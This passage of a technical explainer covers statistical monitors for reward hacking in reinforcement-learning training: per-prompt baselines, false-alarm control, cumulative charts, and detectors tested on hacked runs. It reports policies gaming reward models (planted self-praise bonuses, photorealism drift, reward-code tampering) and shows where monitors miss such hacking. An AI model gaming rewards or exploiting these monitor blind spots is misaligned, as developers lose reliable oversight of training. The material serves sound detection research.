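A new output's percentile is the share of the prompt's frozen outputs that score no higher than it does. Computing it doesn't require dividing by s. The average percentile of a prompt's new outputs is also easy to interpret, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen new output scores at least as high as a randomly chosen frozen one.

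Percentiles are least precise at the top, where a monitor most needs precision. A new output from an unchanged policy outscores all n baseline outputs with probability 1/(n + 1), or almost 5 percent when n is 20. To match the 0.135 percent false-alarm rate of a three-standard-deviation threshold, a prompt would need about 740 baseline outputs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* used between 1 and 20, which was enough for training. Percentiles also cannot distinguish a small improvement from an extreme score when both exceed every baseline score.

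A paired difference is the reward for the current policy's output minus the reward for the frozen model's output, given the same prompt and, for images, the same initial noise. If the paired rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have with independent noise. This advantage shrinks as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

Pairing also works for qualities that are hard to judge from one image. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a policy that drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. A detector could recognize this drift more reliably when given the frozen model's image alongside the new one. Garbled text that nobody requested is visible without a comparison, so the developers used a single-image detector for it. They then used both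 detectors' outputs as training rewards. The policy can exploit a detector used this way, so the monitor needs a separate one that is not used in training.

For most panels, the paired difference in average reward is a good main statistic, and standardized scores are useful for comparing prompts and reward models. Percentiles are a useful check when rewards are far from normally distributed.

### Baselines from a few outputs

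With eight baseline outputs, the standard error of a prompt's mean reward is 0.35 within-prompt standard deviations. The standard deviation is even less certain. An estimate of 0.10, for example, has a 95 percent interval of about 0.07 to 0.20.

A prediction interval allows for both errors. If rewards follow a bell curve, the alarm for one new output should be at

m + t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. The table gives the level that keeps false alarms at 0.135 percent, and the false-alarm rate if the developer uses m + 3s regardless.

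| Baseline outputs | Correct alarm level | False alarms at m + 3s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | m + 10.3s | 3.7% |
| 8 | m + 4.8s | 1.3% |
| 20 | m + 3.5s | 0.4% |
| 50 | m + 3.2s | 0.2% |

These rates are averages over many possible baselines, but each prompt's baseline is frozen, so any errors in it persist. If a prompt's estimated mean is half a standard deviation too low and its estimated spread is 30 percent too small, about 5 percent of its normal outputs will exceed m + 3s at every check. Repeated alarms on the same few prompts often mean those prompts need more baseline outputs.

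Averaging the new outputs also helps. With eight frozen and eight new outputs for a prompt, the difference between their average rewards has a standard error of 0.5 within-prompt standard deviations. Averaging this difference over 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to 0.016. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations on every prompt would be undetectable on any single prompt, but would be more than six standard errors in the panel average. The monitor should therefore test single prompts, groups of similar prompts, and the whole panel.

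Shrinkage makes a small baseline more accurate by moving each prompt's estimated mean part of the way towards the average of all prompts. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive how far to move it in *Shrinking the Variance*. The best fraction is

λ = v / (s² + v),

where v is the variance within prompts divided by the number of outputs per prompt, and s² here is the variance of the prompts' true averages. In the example with a between-prompt share of 0.5, eight outputs per prompt give v = 0.0625 and λ = 0.11. A prompt with an estimated mean of 0.9, in a panel that averages 0.5, would move to about 0.86. With two outputs per prompt, λ rises to a third.

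Their practical formula replaces s² with the variance of the observed means. That variance includes chance variation from sampling, so the formula shrinks somewhat too little. With two outputs, it shrinks by a quarter instead of a third. Using the corrected estimate B from the variance calculation avoids this error.

Zeng and colleagues use the shrunken mean for centering during training. On school mathematics problems, this beat the best alternative's accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points with two, four and eight answers per prompt. For a monitor with eight baseline outputs, shrinkage reduces the average squared error by only 11 percent, and it pulls down the estimates for prompts that really do score high. For a prompt two between-prompt standard deviations above the mean, this bias alone raises the false-alarm rate from 0.135 to about 0.27 percent.

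Shrinkage can also make predictions worse when the data are very sparse. *PEBS* (2026) applies a similar method to human raters, adjusting reward scores to each rater's own scale. With about three ratings per person, shrinkage predicted new ratings worse than ignoring individual differences did. With five or more, it predicted them better, while separate fits without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to do as well as ignoring the differences. The numbers for prompts may differ, but a baseline of two or three outputs is too small to rely on.

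### Prompts without a baseline

A monitor may also have to evaluate outputs for prompts outside the panel. The linear predictor from the March 2026 study by Hasanaliyev and colleagues can estimate a baseline for these prompts from their text alone.

The predictor explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in average reward for one reward model, with 32 sampled answers per prompt, partly because it could tell the study's four categories of prompt apart. Within a category, it explained 19 to 34 percent of the variation for mathematics, 23 to 27 percent for instruction following, 26 to 50 percent for coding and 39 to 49 percent for general chat. For two other reward models, it explained only 22 to 45 percent overall. In a few cases, it did worse within a category than predicting that category's average for every prompt.

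If the predictor explains a fraction R² of the variance between prompts, the rest remains as error in the estimated average and makes the alarm wider. The table shows this effect for a between-prompt share of 0.5 and a known spread within prompts. All figures are in within-prompt standard deviations, and both alarms are set for a false-alarm rate of 0.135 percent.

| Source of the estimated average | Typical error | Alarm level for one output | Alarm level for the average of many outputs |
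|---|---|---|---|
| Eight frozen outputs | 0.35 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Prediction with R² = 0.59 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Prediction with R² = 0.46 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Prediction with R² = 0.22 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Average of all prompts | 1.00 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The wider alarm margin is tolerable for a single output but a much bigger problem for an average, because sampling more new outputs does not reduce the error in the prediction. Even at R² = 0.46, the policy's average reward on an unseen prompt has to rise by more than two standard deviations before the alarm fires.

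In this example, a prediction that explains half the variance between prompts is only as accurate as the average of two outputs from the frozen starting model. A developer who still has that model should therefore sample a few outputs from it for any new prompt that matters. The prediction is still useful then, because shrinking an eight-output average towards it, instead of towards the average of all prompts, makes the result as accurate as the average of ten outputs. If the monitor covers only one category, the developer should use the R² from within that category.

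### Many alarms at once

With 1,000 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 0.135 percent per prompt, an unchanged policy triggers 1.35 alarms per check on average. At least one prompt raises a false alarm in 74 percent of checks, and 50 checks produce about 68 false alarms.

The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5 percent for 1,000 prompts, the monitor can flag a prompt only when its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed, is at most 0.00005. This threshold is equivalent to 3.9 standard deviations, so the monitor misses many moderate changes.

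Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, propose limiting the proportion of false alarms instead. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged cases that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

the k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m,

and flags the first k cases, where q is the acceptable rate. They illustrate it with a trial of heart attack treatments that made 15 comparisons. The fourth-smallest p-value, for deaths in hospital, was 0.0095. Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033 excludes it, but with q = 0.05 the new limit for the fourth value is 0.0133, so the procedure accepts it.

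A monitor with 1,000 prompts and q = 0.1 would flag 50 prompts if the fiftieth-smallest p-value were 0.005 or less. On average, at most a tenth of the flags would be false. But when no prompt has changed, every flag is false, and the procedure only limits how often flags appear, to at most one check in ten. Over 50 checks, that allows about five with false flags.

The proof requires independent results for the unchanged prompts. Using a separate random seed for each output helps to meet this condition within a check, but results from successive checks are not independent because they share the frozen baseline. *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units* (Marshall, Best and colleagues, 2004) addressed multiple testing over both hospitals and time, and applied false discovery rates to yearly death figures from 169 hospital trusts in England and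 Wales.

They also corrected for overdispersion, meaning results that vary more than the statistical model predicts. In hospitals, data errors and unrecorded differences between patients can cause it. In a reward monitor, the cause can be underestimated spreads or a software update that slightly changes the scores. The developer can measure overdispersion by sampling fresh outputs from the frozen model and running them through the monitor as if they came from the policy. If their standardized scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, a level of 3 is really 2.5, and 1,000 prompts give about six false alarms per check. Dividing the scores by 1.2 corrects this.

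Small p-values also depend on the extreme tail of the reward distribution, where the bell curve may fit poorly. A rank test doesn't assume a bell curve. If all eight new outputs for a prompt outscore all eight frozen ones, the p-value is 1 in 12,870, or 0.00008, which is small enough to flag even a single prompt among 1,000 at q = 0.1. With only one new output and 50 frozen ones per prompt, the p-value can't be below 1/51, so the procedure couldn't flag any prompt unless at least 197 of them reached that minimum together.

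### Average guarantees and guarantees for each group

Conformal prediction uses ranks to set an alarm level with a known false-alarm rate for any distribution of scores. Suppose the developer draws 999 prompts at random, scores one frozen output for each, and sets the alarm level at the tenth-highest score. If one more prompt and output come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the alarm level is at most 1 percent.

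This guarantee holds only on average over prompts. In the example with a between-prompt share of 0.5, the alarm would be at about 2.3. It would fire on 10 percent of normal outputs for a prompt two between-prompt standard deviations above the mean, and on 0.05 percent for a typical prompt. The overall rate is still 1 percent, but the guarantee does not correct the differences in false-alarm rates between prompts that a global threshold causes. It also fails if the mix of prompts shifts towards high-scoring ones.

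Setting a separate threshold for each group of prompts guarantees a false-alarm rate for each group, and the guarantee holds even if the mix of groups changes. A 1 percent rate requires at least 99 scores per group. Collecting that many is practical for groups such as "images with text" or "crowded scenes", but doing so for every prompt would take a lot of computation. Within a group, the guarantee applies only to the average across its prompts.

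A compromise that takes less compute is to standardize rewards before setting a shared threshold. For each prompt, the developer estimates the mean and spread from eight frozen outputs and uses them to standardize the reward of a ninth. The ninth output must be separate because outputs used to estimate the mean lie closer to it than new ones do. The developer then pools the standardized scores across prompts to set the alarm threshold. With 1,000 prompts, using the tenth-highest score as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent across the panel and accounts for small baseline samples and non-normal rewards. The rate still varies between prompts, but much less than with raw scores.

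### Detecting slow changes

A slow rise may never cross the alarm level in any single check. A cumulative sum chart adds up the evidence from successive checks with

X_t = max(0, X_(t−1) + W_t),

where X_t is the chart's value after check t, and W_t is positive when the new result looks more like a changed process than an unchanged one. The chart raises an alarm when X_t reaches a limit h.

Steiner and colleagues adapted the chart to a changing mix of patients by making W_t depend on each patient's risk before the operation. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds log(2 / (1 + p)) and a survival subtracts log(1 + p), where p is the patient's estimated risk of death. A death adds 0.67 if the patient was among those at lowest risk, but only 0.26 if the patient was at much higher risk. With a limit of 4.5, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or once every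 nine years at that centre.

The same formula works for pass-or-fail rewards, with the frozen model's success rate on the prompt as p. A pass adds 0.64 if the frozen model passes the prompt 5 percent of the time, and 0.03 if it passes 95 percent of the time. For scores from a reward model, W_t can be z_t − 0.5, where z_t is the panel's average change from the baseline divided by its standard error. With a limit of 5, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 940 checks and detects a steady rise of one standard error in about 10 checks. An alarm that fires when any single check reaches three standard errors gives a false alarm once in 740 checks, but takes 44 checks on average to detect the same rise.

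Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, also recommend the risk-adjusted chart for surgeons and warn that pooling results over a period before testing them can delay detection. Even with risk adjustment, the false-alarm rate depends on the distribution of patients' risks, and *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* examines how changes in that distribution affect the number of false alarms. A fixed panel of prompts avoids this complication because its mix doesn't change.

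Cumulative charts need a much larger baseline than single checks, because any error in the baseline adds up from check to check. Suppose the baseline and each check use eight outputs per prompt. The error in the baseline's panel average is then typically as large as the sampling error of one check. About one baseline in six will be too low by at least that much, and the chart will then raise a false alarm within about ten checks on average. Even with 200 baseline outputs per prompt, a baseline that is too low by a typical amount shortens the time between false alarms from 940 checks to about 200. It is better to use few outputs per check and many in the baseline, and to raise the chart's limit if false alarms are still too common.

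### Alarms during successful training

These false-alarm rates all assume that nothing has changed, but training is meant to raise the reward. After a few hundred steps, most prompts may score above their baselines because the policy has improved. Reviewers can therefore use an alarm on the training reward to decide which prompts to inspect, but it doesn't show that the policy has exploited the reward model. Steiner and colleagues likewise ask an independent clinician to examine the deaths behind each surgical alarm, since the cause may be a risk factor missing from the risk model or a fault elsewhere in the team.

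The monitor can use a second threshold for the training reward, set at the prompt's reviewed ceiling, which is the highest score among outputs that reviewers have found acceptable. Passing the first threshold shows that the outputs have changed, but not that they score above this ceiling. For rewards not used in training, a fall below the frozen baseline is a more useful warning than a rise.

When reviewers have checked a later version of the policy and found its outputs sound, the developer can build a second baseline from it. This makes new changes easier to detect, while the original baseline still shows the total change since training began. Similarly, in surgical monitoring, Steiner and colleagues re-estimate the expected death rate if performance improves, because a chart based on the old rate would be slow to detect a later decline in performance. The developer should never let a new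 baseline replace the old one automatically, because the baseline would then become a moving average.

The developer should keep the outputs as well as their scores, because the outputs must be rescored whenever the reward model changes. If the sampling settings change, the developer needs to generate new outputs from the frozen model. At the speed Ba and colleagues report for computing their fixed frontier, a baseline of 50 images for each of 1,000 prompts takes 24 minutes on the same hardware, and a check with eight images per prompt takes about four minutes.

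## Testing whether a monitor catches reward hacking

The alarm level determines how often a monitor fires when nothing has changed. To test whether the monitor also fires when the policy starts to exploit the reward model, a developer needs training runs in which people have judged when the exploitation began.

Reward scores can't replace that judgment, because a large rise may be real improvement and a hacked image may have an ordinary score. Hong and colleagues published the scores for some of their pairs of sound and defective images. For "a wooden table and a fabric hat", the sound image scored 0.2878 on HPS and the defective one 0.2893. HPS scores for a single prompt typically vary by several times that gap, so an alarm on HPS couldn't separate the two images. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the gap was much wider, but the defective image again scored higher (0.2896 versus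 0.2272).

### Replaying a monitor on finished runs

The developer keeps the outputs from every checkpoint of several finished runs, including some without reward hacking. Reviewers label each panel prompt's outputs as hacked or sound, without knowing the training step or the score. A prompt's onset is the first checkpoint where at least half of its outputs are hacked. The developer then runs the monitor over the checkpoints in order. The monitor's settings must come from other runs, and at each checkpoint it must not use data from later ones.

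Each prompt has its own result, as in this invented run with a check every 100 steps.

| Prompt | Judged onset | First alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | None | Step 300 | False alarm |
| Market square | Step 200 | None | Miss |
| Portrait | Step 300 | Step 400 | Caught after 100 steps |
| Street sign | Step 400 | Step 200 | False alarm |

The monitor gave a timely alarm on only one of the three hacked prompts, but it looks perfect for the run as a whole because the first hacking and the first alarm both came at step 200. Averaging the delays for the portrait and the street sign is also misleading, because the result, −50 steps, implies that the monitor detected hacking before it began.

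An alarm before the onset can be correct, since up to half of a prompt's outputs may already be hacked by then. Reviewers should check the outputs that triggered the alarm and count it as false only if none of them are hacked. The replay should continue after a false alarm to show whether the monitor fires again after the onset.

A fair comparison sets the global threshold and the per-prompt baselines to the same false-alarm rate on the clean runs. Otherwise, the monitor that raises more alarms will miss less hacking and look better. The developer can then compare the two monitors' miss rates separately on prompts with low and high normal rewards. A global alarm for high scores should miss the most hacking on prompts with low normal rewards.

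### Dating the onset

The measured delay depends on how the developer defines the onset of hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define it in *SimHack* as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack. They trained language models on coding tasks in 325 runs with 33 training recipes. The onset varied between recipes and between runs that differed only in their random seed. When they split ten runs of the same recipe into two sets of five, the median onsets of the two sets differed by 24 percent on average. A test therefore needs several runs of each recipe.

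In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a flaw into the reward, which made it easier to date when reward hacking began. One language model judged the quality of each answer, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as praise of itself or a particular closing phrase. The researchers trained a small language model with eight combinations of task and feature, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of them.

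They defined the onset as the first step where the bonus had raised the average reward by a set amount and the feature appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of these cut-offs, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the full range as an interval. The interval was 4 steps wide in one run and 142 in another. An alarm 80 steps after the onset would be clearly late in the first run, but still within the interval in the second.

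Under these definitions, the average reward may have moved only a little by the onset. The cut-offs for the average bonus were between 0.08 and 0.12, which means only about 16 to 24 percent of answers were earning the bonus.

As a check, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers without knowing the training step or the reward. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each of the others. People can recognize the planted features reliably, but the cut-offs determine the onsets. A developer who wants to test a monitor on real hacking would have to replace those cut-offs with human labels.

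### Detectors tested on six text runs

Wang and colleagues used the six hacked runs to compare several detectors. The best was an agent, a language model that can open any checkpoint, run calculations and compare early answers with late ones. A simpler monitor read three answers, along with the policy's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Another version also received the reward scores. The table gives the step at which each detector placed the onset of hacking.

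| Task and planted feature | Onset (interval) | Agent | Simple monitor | Simple monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| Instructions, word choice | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| Health, word choice | 91 (91–95) | 86 | None | None |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | None | None |
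| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | None | None |

The simple monitor detected hacking in every run on following instructions but in none on health questions, so it missed half of the runs. According to the researchers, a single answer can look normal, and the shortcut becomes visible only in comparison with earlier answers. For example, a reassuring last line is unremarkable in one health answer but suspicious if it starts to appear in most of them.

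With access to the scores, the monitor still missed the same three runs, and its total error on the other three rose from 217 to 300 steps.

A test should always report misses alongside timing errors. A general coding agent using Claude Opus detected hacking in all six runs, with a total timing error of 274 steps. The simple monitor's total of 217 looks better only because it excludes the runs it missed.

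Six runs are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. A detector that misses three of the six could have a true miss rate anywhere from 12 to 88 percent, and even one that catches all six could still have one as high as about 39 percent.

The agent's timing is also better than a live monitor could achieve, because the agent searched the complete logs and could use late answers to interpret early ones. The comparison covers only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors would raise an alarm on a clean run.

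### One image prompt over 500 training steps

Ba and colleagues tested whether simple reward statistics can detect hacking in image training. They generated 50 images for one prompt at each of five checkpoints, and human experts judged that hacking caused by HPS began at step 200. The table gives the average rewards, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns, which are not from the paper, show the change in average reward since step 100 divided by its standard error, assuming independent images and, for HPS, a standard deviation of 0.0085 at every checkpoint.

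| Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 | Change by step 200 | Change by step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.2879 (0.0426) | 0.2673 (0.0416) | 0.2200 (0.0316) | 0.1917 (0.0245) | 0.1592 (0.0229) | −2.4 | −9.1 |
| ICT | 0.7835 (0.1241) | 0.8329 (0.1180) | 0.8729 (0.0815) | 0.8580 (0.0857) | 0.8658 (0.0859) | +2.0 | +4.3 |
| HPS | 0.2556 | 0.2528 | 0.2448 | 0.2296 | 0.2238 | −1.6 | −6.4 |
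| HP | 0.7792 (0.0011) | 0.7796 (0.0012) | 0.7802 (0.0007) | 0.7799 (0.0009) | 0.7804 (0.0007) | +1.7 | +5.4 |

They also used KL divergence to measure how far each set of images was from a reference distribution.

| Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
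| HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

Ba and colleagues conclude that none of these statistics both detects hacking and identifies the reward responsible. They see no clear abnormality in the averages and standard deviations at step 200. The KL figures jump at that step, but for all four rewards at once.

Their conclusion about averages is too pessimistic if the monitor has a baseline for the prompt. Compared with step 100, the fall in CLIP score is suggestive at step 200 and unmistakable at step 300. A global alarm for average CLIP scores below 0.20 would not fire until step 400. A higher global threshold would fire sooner but would also flag prompts whose CLIP scores are normally low.

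This is still only one prompt, and step 100 is a poor baseline because the policy had already trained for 100 steps. The fall at step 200 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Noise alone would produce a difference of 2.4 standard errors about 1.5 percent of the time in a single comparison, but about 6 percent of the time in at least one of four rewards. Counting the standard deviations and KL figures as well would weaken the evidence further.

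The averages also don't identify the cause. If the policy was exploiting HPS, we would expect the HPS score to rise, but it fell. The ICT and HP scores rose, so an alarm for rising rewards would have flagged the two reward models that the method later kept. The experts may have recognized HPS by its visual artifacts, which the paper describes as over-saturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes.

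HPS may have fallen because the method dropped it at step 200 of the main training run and went back to step 100, so the policy was no longer rewarded for raising it. The paper doesn't say whether the table follows that run. Even if it does, dropping HPS would not explain the fall in CLIP, which remained a training reward until step 600.

The jump in the KL figures makes them look more useful for an alarm than they are. By step 300, they had fallen back to roughly their step-100 levels or below, although the hacking continued. At that step, KL ranged from 4.9 to 19.5 across three prompts, about as widely as it varied for this one prompt during training. A global KL threshold would therefore have the same problem as a global reward threshold.

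The size of the jump is also hard to explain. Between steps 100 and 200, the average ICT score moved by only 0.4 standard deviations. Two bell curves that far apart have a KL divergence of less than 0.1. KL estimates from 50 images depend heavily on how the calculation treats score ranges that contain no images, and the paper doesn't describe its method.

### Adding a second reward model

The monitor needs information beyond the training reward to determine whether a change in reward is harmful, and the easiest source is a second reward model.

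The second model must have different weaknesses from the first. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, scores from an aesthetic predictor also rose, so a monitor using that predictor as its check would have confirmed the apparent improvement. Scores for detecting the requested objects fell, which was a useful warning. PickScore and two other measures showed no consistent trend.

Their image pairs give a rough idea of how many comparisons such a check needs. ImageReward, the most accurate of the existing reward models on those pairs, scored the defect-free image higher 68 percent of the time, counting each tie as half. If every new image for a prompt had a defect and every image from the frozen model had none, the frozen model's images would win about 68 percent of comparisons instead of the expected 50 percent. That difference is only about one standard error with eight pairs, but more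 than eleven with 1,000. ImageReward could therefore reveal widespread defects across a panel, but not on a single prompt with eight images.

The reward that Hong and colleagues built to detect visual defects does better, preferring the defect-free image in 161 of the 202 pairs. They developed it with about 200 images of this kind, so it may be less accurate on other defects.

### Asking a vision-language model

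Ba and colleagues used a vision-language model, rather than reward statistics, to judge when to drop a reward. They gave it an image from the starting model, examples of how images collapse under each of the four rewards, and a written description of each kind of collapse.

GPT-4o agreed with experts on 90.5 percent of 200 samples, Qwen3-VL-32B on 87.5 percent, and GLM-4.5V on 84.0 percent. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL-32B is only six samples, which could easily be chance.

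An agreement rate also combines misses and false alarms. If 180 of the 200 samples had been hacked, a judge that always answered "hacked" would have scored 90 percent. The paper doesn't give the share of hacked samples or results for separate prompts. Because the judge works from examples of known failures, its accuracy on new failures could be lower.

The judge's main advantage over the averages is that it can suggest a cause. Each check took 12 seconds and cost $0.015, so a developer could shorten the delay by running checks more often than every 100 steps.

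### Comparing with the frozen model's output

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes how to build checks for failures that a policy has learned. The developers first trained a policy without hacking checks, then inspected 205 of its failures. The two recurring types were the garbled text and the drift towards photorealism mentioned earlier.

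The photorealism check compares the policy's image with the frozen model's. A vision-language model judges each pair in both orders, because such models can favour whichever image comes first.

The check applies only to prompts that ask for a style other than photorealism, since photorealism is a fault in a cartoon but not in a portrait photograph. To test this restriction, the developers also trained a policy with the checks active on every prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained policy's images with the starting model's. With one preference reward, restricting the checks raised the win rate from 55.9 to 63.5 percent. With another, it made almost no difference (57.0 versus 57.1 percent).

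During training, a detected failure cancels any positive preference reward for that image, but passing the check earns nothing. When the developers instead rewarded images for passing, which gives the policy a new score to exploit, the win rate with the first preference reward was 52.6 percent.

These results don't show how accurately the checks detect hacking, because the paper reports no miss or false-alarm rates. The policy trained without the checks won 64.2 percent of comparisons, slightly more than the 63.5 percent with them. The text check may have worked, since clean text accounted for 9 percent of wins with the checks and 3 percent without.

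A developer can measure false alarms by giving the judge two images that the frozen model made from different random noise. Neither image should win more often than the other. To measure misses, the developer needs pairs in which people agree that the policy's image has drifted.

### Thresholds on a detector's score

A detector that returns a score also needs a threshold, and using the same threshold for every detector can fail too. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to estimate the probability of reward hacking in 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets, and flagged every transcript that scored at least 50 percent. At this threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2 percent of clean transcripts, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3 percent.

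Accuracy also varied between datasets. For the four strongest models tested on all six datasets, it was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on two datasets of long transcripts with tool use than on the other four. The share of hacked transcripts these models caught was also about 25 to 28 percentage points lower on those two datasets. Adjusting the threshold would not fully solve the problem, because the models were also worse at ranking hacked transcripts above clean ones. The two groups of datasets differ in length, task and labelling method, so the study doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

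Results varied even more between kinds of hacking. Gemini was right on 99.7 percent of transcripts in the category for tampering with the reward code, but on only 67.4 percent in the category for interfering with the test environment. The second figure is imprecise because that category had at most 43 examples.

About half of the transcripts in this benchmark contain hacking, but hacking may be rare early in training. Gemini's published figures imply that it catches about 89 percent of hacked transcripts. If only 1 percent of outputs were hacked and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, only about 29 percent of its flags would be correct. A developer should therefore test the detector on hacked and normal outputs in the proportions that occur in training, and check that reviewers can handle the number of flags.
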